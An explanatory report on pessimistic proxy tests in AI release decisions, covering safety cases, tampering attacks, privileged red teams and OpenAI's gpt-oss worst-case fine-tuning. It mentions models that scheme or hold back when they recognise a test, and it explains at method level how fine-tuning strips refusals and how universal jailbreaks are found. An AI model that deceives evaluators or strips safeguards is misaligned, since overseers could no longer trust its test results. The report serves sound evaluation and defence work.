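# The costs of overly pessimistic tests in decisions to deploy AI

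## What a pessimistic proxy is and what passing or failing one shows

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to see whether they could do serious harm, either by helping a person who intends it or by acting on their own. The results help the companies decide whether to deploy a model, for whom, and under what restrictions. A *pessimistic proxy* is a test that stands in for a real threat but is deliberately designed to be harder on the system than the designers expect the threat to be. For example, they might let testers retrain the model to be harmful even though the public will only be able to type questions to it.

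The *realistic threat* is the attackers, or the behaviour by the model itself, that a deployment will probably face, with their real skill, access, time and motives. *Slack* is the difference or ratio between the risk that the proxy indicates and the risk from the realistic threat. Designers add slack on purpose to reduce the chance of a *missed danger*, a result that clears a system whose true risk was too high. In return, they accept more *false alarms*, results that call for a safeguard or delay that the true risk did not warrant.

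Here, a system passes a test if the model cannot do the hazardous task or the testers cannot get past its protections, so a model that does badly at a hacking exercise has passed.

### Testing a stand-in for the harm

The most obvious reason to use a proxy is that the real test would be a disaster if the model succeeded. A responsible developer won't test whether a model can help build a biological weapon by having someone build one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) suggests a harmless substitute, a set of questions about bioweapon development on which the model must score above 50% to raise concern. For the concern that an AI system might earn money and copy itself across the internet, the paper's example is whether the system can use a web browser, without help, to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

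A result like this means little until someone connects it to the decision to deploy. A *safety case* does this with a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting. Six British industries already use safety cases. For AI, Clymer and colleagues take the claim to be that the probability of catastrophe over the deployment period is below some threshold, with 0.1% as an illustration. Developers are still some way from meeting that standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

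The simplest safety case is the inability argument, in which the developer argues that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards. *Safeguards* are protections the developer adds, such as training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, or banning accounts. The argument starts with a *red team*, people or AI systems that the developer pays or instructs to find weaknesses before release by trying to defeat a system's safeguards. The red team lists the strategies by which a user, or the AI system itself, could bring about the harm if nothing restrained it. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them couldn't carry out the strategies either. Testers try to get the model to do these tasks, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on worked examples). If the model still can't do them, the developer argues that it can't do the harm.

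Several supporting claims must also hold. Fine-tuning must bring out what the model can do, the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be about as good at finding strategies as the attackers will be.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. For example, someone who cannot read a circuit diagram cannot design a radar set, but many people who can read one cannot design a radar set either. Similarly, a model that answers the biology questions correctly may still be unable to do the dangerous task. A test with this structure is a *rule-out test*. A pass, meaning that the model cannot do the proxy task, shows that the danger is absent, but a failure does not show that it is present.

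Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They want to rule out *uplift*, which is how much more likely someone is to succeed at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. They advise starting with the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least sophisticated abilities. In their main example, a person with no technical training uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Evaluators set the pass mark by measuring how well novices and apprentices score without the model.

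Goemans and colleagues also recommend a cautious pass mark, in case attackers know ways to improve the model that the evaluators don't. The test is then pessimistic in two ways, because the scenario is easy and a low score is enough to fail. Both make a pass more convincing, but they also make a harmless model more likely to fail.

Weak models can pass such tests by a wide margin. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early and very limited language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they rate the inability argument as weak at scaling to more capable models, since any system able to automate half of the economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The shift away from this argument is visible in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), whose worked safety case relies mainly on control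 measures and safeguards, and whose review finds "a strong case" for dropping the inability branch altogether. As models improve, failure becomes the usual result, and it matters more how much a failure shows.

### Ways of making a proxy pessimistic

There are three main ways to load a test against the system:

- In a *tampering attack*, a term from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, testers try to bring out harmful abilities by changing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) or its internal activations (the values it computes along the way), and not only its inputs.
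- A *privileged red team* has more knowledge, access, time or freedom than the realistic threat would have, in line with the advice of Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, that a red team's means should equal or exceed those of the expected attackers.
- An *assumed-adversarial model* is one that testers treat as if it were deliberately working against its developers, because a model that was "scheming", which Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, might behave well whenever it expected a test.

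### Why testers lean towards the worst case

Testers never find every attack, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). However long testers search, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model is capable of.

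The shortfall can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software weaknesses. In the first tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. It then exploited 71% in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The model, now an old one, was unchanged between the two results. A developer who had treated 5% as the upper limit would have underestimated what the model could do with repeated attempts by a factor of twenty.

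Attackers also have more time than testers. A test before release takes weeks, while a popular model may face years of attempts by a growing crowd of people who share what they learn. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore want the red team to continue after release, watching black markets and social media for new methods, and they want the developer to respond before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. That only works if the developer can still change the system. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and alter, so its release cannot be undone. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight, because it has to cover methods of attack that do not yet exist. The same applies when the harm itself would be permanent, such as deaths in a pandemic, since an unnecessary delay eventually ends.

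Engineers in other fields have long tested beyond the load they expect. The airliner rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) require a safety factor of 1.5 on the limit load. The online edition, the eCFR, has the same factor for helicopters and defines limit loads as the greatest loads expected in service. Che and colleagues draw on this tradition in their argument for tampering attacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds the example of nuclear regulators, who require several layers of defence and an explicit analysis of the remaining uncertainty instead of judging a plant by its expected outcome. It argues that excellent average performance can hide rare and severe failures, and that for AI the rare failures are the ones that count.

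The comparison with aircraft load tests is good but incomplete. An aircraft engineer knows that the test load is 1.5 times the expected load, because a rule fixes the ratio. Someone who fine-tunes a model on hazardous material and then finds that it answers hazardous questions has also tested beyond the expected load, but nobody has measured how far beyond, and the ratio could be 1.5 or 500.

### When "pessimistic" is only a label

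A test can be very strict about one way a system might cause harm and not check another at all. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that the model lacked at least one of these. If a misaligned AI does need both, testing for stealth is a sound way to rule out the harm.

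*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of six outside reviewers, gives two counterexamples to that premise, both software failures at companies. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent over four million orders within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Access to a privileged system and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause both events, without any stealth.

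The second case, Knight Capital, is weaker than the first because its loss falls well short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, which don't prove that an AI system could cause the same harm on purpose. CrowdStrike still casts doubt on the premise, because it shows that a single accepted change can cause severe financial harm under normal oversight. A model could pass every test of stealth and still be able to cause harm this way.

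Barnett and Thiergart make the general point in *Declare and Justify* that a proxy no longer supports a strong argument if there is even one unanticipated path to the dangerous task. They think evaluators with enough expertise may be able to close off the paths that human attackers would find. They see no clear way to do so for an AI system acting by itself, which might succeed by means that no human would use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists the same worry among its objections, that comparison with human skill may understate the risk when the AI's strategies have no human counterpart. Anyone who relies on a test as pessimistic therefore has to show that it is pessimistic for each route to the harm.

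### What a pass and a failure are worth

An invented example shows how much each result should change a developer's mind if the proxy really is pessimistic. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 models are dangerous. The test catches 99% of the dangerous models, but it is so severe that it also fails 40% of the safe ones.

| Invented example | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
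| Pass | 5 | 5,700 | 5,705 | 0.09% |
| Fail | 495 | 3,800 | 4,295 | 11.5% |
| All models | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to under 0.1%. Failing raises it only to about 11.5%, so nearly nine out of ten failures are false alarms, even though the test misses just one dangerous model in a hundred.

A pass changes the odds of danger much more than a failure does. A dangerous model passes 1% of the time and a safe one 60% of the time, so a pass divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 60. A failure multiplies those odds by only about 2.5, because a dangerous model fails 99% of the time and a safe one 40% of the time. The final probability also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of models were dangerous to begin with, a model that failed would have about a 38% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed would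 have roughly a 0.4% chance.

If the test were so harsh that every model failed it, safe or dangerous, a failure would leave the chance of danger at 5%, the same as before the test. The red team might have produced a frightening demonstration, but the developer would have learned nothing about this model in particular.

Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, in general, the strength of the evidence from a result depends on how much more often a procedure succeeds against dangerous systems than against acceptable ones. If a campaign breaks 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a given model lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. With rates of 90% and 85%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5, and if both rates are 90%, they do not change. Kaur concludes that the attack success rate, the number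 red teams most often publish, is the wrong measure of a test's worth because it leaves out the acceptable systems.

The 99% in the example is hard to reach. Kaur calculates that a model which produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing a fixed set of 520 prompts with no harmful answers. Passing an ordinary benchmark can therefore be very weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare, and this is the best statistical argument for testing models under more pressure. The extra pressure catches more unsafe models, but it usually fails more safe ones too, and the developer needs to know both rates.

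To estimate how often a procedure catches dangerous models, Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often it brings that ability out. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the resulting rate. Estimating how often the procedure flags acceptable models is harder, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. The positive control can also overstate the catch rate if the model being tested recognises the test and holds back, but the reference model did not. A pass is then weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than the measured rate would imply.

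### Screen first, then test realistically

Because a pass is much more informative than a failure, a pessimistic test is best used as a quick first screen. If a system passes, it needs no further work on that danger, provided the test covers the ways the danger could arise. If it fails, the developer runs a slower, more realistic test before drawing conclusions.

Environmental regulators have worked this way for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes its practice in *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types*. An assessor first makes a quick estimate of people's exposure to a chemical, using default values and conservative assumptions. If even that estimate is low enough, the assessor can rule the exposure out. If it isn't, the assessor replaces the assumptions with site measurements and better models, and repeats the process until the answer is good enough for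 the decision. Canada used a similar tiered approach to sort through 23,000 substances. In a passage that the training provider PDHengineer reproduces, EPA says that screening assessments of ecological risk give high confidence that a risk is low, but are not meant as definitive estimates of actual risk.

The invented example can be extended with a follow-up test that catches 95% of dangerous models, fails only 5% of safe ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the screen. Of the 4,295 models that failed the screen, about 3,635 pass the follow-up test, nearly all of them safe. About 660 fail both tests. Roughly 71% of those are dangerous, compared with 11.5% of all the models that failed the screen, so failing both tests is a much better basis for a costly safeguard. The developer also avoids running the expensive follow-up test on the 5,705 models that passed the screen.

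However, the second test wrongly clears about 25 dangerous models that the screen had caught, raising the total missed from 5 to about 30. A realistic test brings back some of the exposure to unknown attacks that the pessimism was meant to cover. Whether the second test is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, a stricter set of protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but its results on key evaluations were clearly better than the previous model's, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need". The model had failed a rule-out test, and Anthropic described the result as no more than that. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and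 might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal rules. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026 that the model did meet the threshold. It reported that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of strongly defended targets, without a human directing each step. Dismissing the first warning as the product of an overcautious test would therefore have been a mistake.

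A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it with heavy safeguards, as Anthropic did, and do the realistic testing while they are in place. But with an open-weight model, the realistic testing has to come before release, because nobody can restore the safeguards afterwards.

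## Tampering attacks as an upper bound on misuse

Whether a tampering attack is pessimistic depends on what access the public will have to the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, a tester who retrains the model is using a stronger attack than any user can. This is deliberate, because the tester hopes the retrained model's output will be at least as bad as anything a prompt could produce, including prompts nobody has found yet.

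If the company publishes the weights, some people will certainly retrain the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tampering is then the realistic threat, and a test that leaves it out is too optimistic. A test that includes tampering can still be pessimistic, but only in what it assumes about the attackers' budget, their skill and the other tools they could use instead. The same is true of a closed model if the company lets customers fine-tune it, or if someone steals the weights.

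With a closed model, tampering can give an upper bound on misuse because the tester can use a kind of attack that users don't have. Attackers can also tamper with an open-weight model, so the worst result a tester gets by tampering with one is only a lower bound on what attackers could get, unless the tester is clearly better equipped. The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*), a warning that is hardest to answer for open-weight models.

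### Whether tampering covers the prompts nobody has found

Che and colleagues tested the closed-model use directly. They applied eight *unlearning* methods, which try to remove chosen knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The methods targeted knowledge of biology that could help with weapons as well as research. For each method, they saved eight versions of the model at different stages. They also included one model that another team had published, for a total of 65.

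They measured how much hazardous knowledge a model could still show with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%. They then ran eleven attacks on every model. Five changed only the text sent to the model, two needed access to its activations, and four needed access to its weights. Nobody had used the five text attacks in training the models, so these could stand in for attacks that a developer had not foreseen.

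Two of the attacks on the weights used fine-tuning to try to restore the hazardous knowledge. The better one matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that only the co-authors from the institute knew in detail. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. The second result is more relevant to developers, because real attackers won't share their methods in advance either.

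Neither result gives the probability that the bound will hold for the next model. All 65 models descend from one original, and versions made with the same method are likely to resemble each other. The bound also holds only in most cases and is not guaranteed, because a good prompt can sometimes beat brief retraining. On the original model, before any unlearning, the best text attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%, though this gap is small and tampering had little hidden knowledge to recover there.

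The experiments had other limits. Success at tampering on WMDP-Bio poorly predicted how models did on the UK institute's own biology evaluation, which used different questions, so a bound on one hazardous ability can't be assumed to hold for related ones. Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success at one kind of attack predicted success at the other.

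### How loose the bound is

For each unlearning method, Che and colleagues published the scores of the version that best combined removing hazardous knowledge with preserving general ability. The slack in the last column below is the best tampering score minus the best text score. This gap in test scores is only a rough proxy for a gap in risk.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Slack (points) |
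|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 40 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 32 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 7 |

With representation rerouting, tampering brought back nearly all the lost knowledge, while the best text attack raised the score by two points. A company that planned to keep this model on its servers, and looked only at the tampering score, would conclude that unlearning had achieved almost nothing. The tampering score was 2.4 times the best text-attack score for representation rerouting. For RMU it was 23 points higher (1.7 times), and for TAR only 7 points higher (1.2 times).

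The tampering test's pessimism varies too much to correct by subtracting a standard amount. If a developer subtracted 25 points every time, the estimate for representation rerouting would be 41%, well above the 28% that the best prompt achieved. The estimate for RMU would be 32%, slightly below what a prompt had already achieved. The estimate for TAR would be 11%, which is worse than guessing and far below the 29% that a text attack reached.

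TAR's small slack is also unimpressive because its model had lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on a test where the original model scored 0.78. The gradient difference model was about as damaged, at 0.13, but had the largest slack of all, so the damage a method did to the model did not predict its slack.

The true slack may be smaller than the table suggests, because five text attacks are a small sample of what people will try. If a persistent user found a prompt that raised the rerouted model's score to 45%, its slack would fall from 38 points to 21. The tampering scores could also be too low, in which case the true slack would be larger. Given this uncertainty, a developer can't rely on those 38 points as a margin.

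Tampering can also help rank models by how vulnerable they are to prompts, but the best attacks for ranking are different from those that set the upper bound. Results from milder changes, such as pruning part of the network or fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of text attacks, including the UK institute's, fairly well. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst text attack, its correlation with the real outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest but useful gain. Although they are the more pessimistic test, the tampering attacks also took less computation than the leading automated searches for prompts.

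### When tampering is the realistic threat

Che and colleagues worked with only one family of 8-billion-parameter models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering attack. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one attack.

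Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early runs on larger ones gave similar results. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88, and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93. However, Hossain and colleagues did not compare tampering with prompting, so the evidence that tampering gives an upper bound on misuse through prompting still comes from one model family.

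They also made the tampering tests fairer by discarding any result in which the model had lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, one Qwen model looked very harmful after tampering, even though its general score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker, so counting it as dangerous would be a false alarm. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode, also sets the condition that the attacker wants a model that complies and is still capable. Any tester can adopt this limit to reduce some of the overestimate of misuse without assuming a weaker attacker.

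A developer could report the same defence as a success or a failure depending only on the budget it gave the attacker. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster against an attacker with a small training budget and very little harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster cut the harm score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, none of the settings they tried for Booster or a second defence brought the score below 0.82.

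For most open-weight releases, the stronger attacker is the realistic one. Casper and colleagues estimate that even against a model that resists thousands of steps of retraining, an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also found that the best defences withstand several hundred steps when outside teams test them, although their inventors often report thousands or tens of thousands. In the *TamperBench* experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so users can weaken them without malicious intent.

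Removing hazardous material from the training data may protect a model for longer than other safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that the institute and its partners found this could be over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added later. But it has not worked everywhere. OpenAI filtered and thinned out the biology in the training data for its gpt-oss models, and the larger one still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model without the same thinning.

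A developer testing an open-weight model should therefore give its refusals almost no credit, which is realistic rather than pessimistic because removing them is easy and common. But a high harm score on *TamperBench* shows only that a model complies with harmful requests, not that its help would be useful. An 8-billion-parameter model may agree to assist with a weapon but have very little of the knowledge needed, so the developer still has to find out what the model can do once it has stopped refusing.

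### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer that question before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested whether it reached the "High" level in OpenAI's internal rules on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

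The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could not build a similar model from scratch, and so had a reason to want this one. The researchers then simulated the attack using the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers could match that capability, so the test was pessimistic about attackers' skill.

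The test was less pessimistic about the attacker's effort. Wallace and colleagues say that they may not have reached the model's full ability because their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and they did not put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A patient attacker might do better on all of these. The "worst case" in the paper's title therefore applies to one particular attacker.

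Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test, under six headings: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money well, and partly covers knowledge of the field. It leaves out how many people the attacker has and how long they can work. Filling in all six headings would let readers see which assumptions are generous to the attacker.

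The test can assume an attacker with a million-dollar budget even though the "High" level is about novices, because the attacker and the novices need not be the same people. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI explain in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then download. The test assumes that someone will both spend the money and share the result, and a developer can ask how likely that is.

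The fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' 20%. On tests that involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model stayed below the experts even after extra training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the fine-tuned model and o3 did about equally well on average.

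In cybersecurity the fine-tuning changed very little. The model had not been refusing those tasks, and it mostly failed because of general weaknesses such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. It scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. For this one model and one team of testers, tampering affected the results much more in biology than in cybersecurity, so a developer can't assume that a discount worked out in one field will apply in another.

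OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. This contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Part of the reasoning was that OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", and the fine-tuned model was generally no better than o3. That reasoning holds only if the judgement about o3 was right, and in biology the margin was thin.

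### What the outside reviewers could and could not check

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method and noted that the margin was thin. The o3 model had already beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in published laboratory procedures, so the conclusion depended heavily on that one benchmark. Both o3 and the fine-tuned model later also scored below the experts on a new test of the same kind of skill, which somewhat strengthened the conclusion.

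METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI adopted nine. One urgent recommendation was to check ProtocolQA further, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overstated how well models did. OpenAI fixed the fault and reran all the models. If the fault had remained, it could have caused a false alarm unrelated to OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker.

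Errors of this kind make a test more pessimistic than anyone intended. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can score too well when the test questions resemble its training data. It adds that simple statistics, such as the length of a genetic sequence, are enough to solve some biology benchmarks. Testers should look for such errors before deciding how much pessimism to build in deliberately. Otherwise they can't tell how much of a bad result comes from the attack and how much from errors in the test.

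OpenAI only partly met the urgent request for clear criteria for reaching "High". It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can judge how hard OpenAI pushed the model, but they don't know what score would have stopped the release. The passing result would be more informative if OpenAI had published that score.

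The review was also narrow. METR could only suggest changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then published the new weights. The start-up's version could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

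### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would make the world noticeably more dangerous than it already was. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk without it

A worst-case test can show that releasing a model would add little risk, even when the model looks dangerous by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer won't release a model that gives a given group of attackers more than a 1% chance of success. The worst-case test suggests a chance of at most 3%, so the model fails. But tests of models already available to download suggest that the same attackers have at least a 2.8% chance today. Releasing the new model would therefore add at most 0.2 percentage points, and holding it back would prevent very little misuse.

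The subtraction is cautious if the first figure is an upper bound and the second a lower bound, because the true difference then can't be larger than the calculated one. OpenAI came close to this when it fine-tuned its own model but tested rival open models as they were. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. In that respect the comparison overstated what gpt-oss would add, which made a pass more convincing.

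The choice of baseline can also skew the result in the other direction, making a new release look safer than it is by crediting attackers with tools they can't really use. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, as a rough upper limit on what someone could get by working around the public version's refusals. That comparison is reasonable for judging how capable gpt-oss is, but it could overstate what attackers already have, because a closed model's owner can block prompts and ban accounts.

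OpenAI's baseline also changed during the test. At first, the main open model used for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through, two other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added these to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored highest on some tests, but no open model led on all of them.

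So other companies' releases helped to justify OpenAI's. This reasoning makes sense for judging what one release will change, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up. In the invented example, ten releases that each added 0.2 points would raise the attackers' chance from 2.8% to 4.8%, and none of them would have failed the marginal test. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

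Two models with the same score may still differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up, and either difference could matter more to an attacker than a few points on a benchmark. Zhang adds that developers rarely use the same baseline, which makes their claims about marginal risk hard to compare. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore name the models in the baseline, say whether it fine-tuned them too, and report the absolute result next to the difference.

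### How common these tests are in 2026

Few developers report testing open-weight models this way. Casper and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. The ten included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3, but only the documents for OpenAI's gpt-oss mentioned tampering tests. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them, and others may have started since then.

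The use of tampering tests lags behind the advice to run them. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning a "crucial step" for open-weight releases, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends it for biological abilities. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the ten model families whose documents included no tampering tests, but in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Z.AI now treats such tests as a necessary step.

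Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to analyse both worst-case and marginal risk, then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish the weights of a green model, whose risk is broadly acceptable even if others modify it maliciously. The developer releases a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspends the release of a red one. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models, and a model that exceeds them needs the most.

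Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Approved security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access through its servers and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework does not specify whether those evaluations included tampering.

The framework also recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, partly because people can alter them. A developer who follows this advice should not count tampering twice. If the developer tests the model as released, a lower threshold allows for the danger attackers might add. If the developer first fine-tunes the model to be as dangerous as possible, the test score already includes much of that danger, and lowering the threshold for the same reason would only produce more false alarms. A stricter threshold can still make sense for other reasons, such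 as the inability to monitor users, but the developer should state the reason.

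## Red teams given more than a real attacker has

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can test its safeguards by hiring a privileged red team. The testers try to get past the safeguards by typing prompts, as most attackers must. The way the company chooses, pays, informs and grades the testers determines how pessimistic the test is.

Clymer and colleagues go through these choices in the appendices of their 2025 safety case for misuse safeguards. Experts write a list of harmful requests that covers the steps of a dangerous project. Each tester tries to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests the tester succeeds with and how many hours that takes. An uplift model then turns the testers' hours into an estimate of risk. They assume the attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend.

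### What each privilege adds

Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards and drop any who did much worse than the others. Skilled testers make the developer less likely to miss a weakness that a patient attacker would eventually find. They also make the test too pessimistic, because an expert can do more in an hour than a novice, by an amount that varies from one system to the next.

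In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts tested the biological safeguards on two models released six months apart. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a way round the safeguards that works on a wide range of harmful requests. They found one for the first model in 10 minutes because they could use a method that was already public. A novice who knew how to search the internet might have done nearly as well. They had to invent a method for the second model, which took over seven hours. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but it did not measure this.

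Paying red teamers well exaggerates the risk less than it seems to, because the money mostly makes up for their lack of a motive. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and would not let them own shares in the developer, since shareholders gain if the model ships. These rules protect against testers who get bored or would rather not find anything. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company offers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. Few attackers earn that much, but a person determined to build a weapon may work for months without pay.

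Testers should also know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will. If the developer plans to publish a description of its filters at launch, testers who haven't read it will know less than attackers can. Giving testers internal documents about the filters as well makes the test account for leaks and for users who work out the design by trial and error. It also gives testers an advantage over real attackers, which shrinks as users learn more about the filters.

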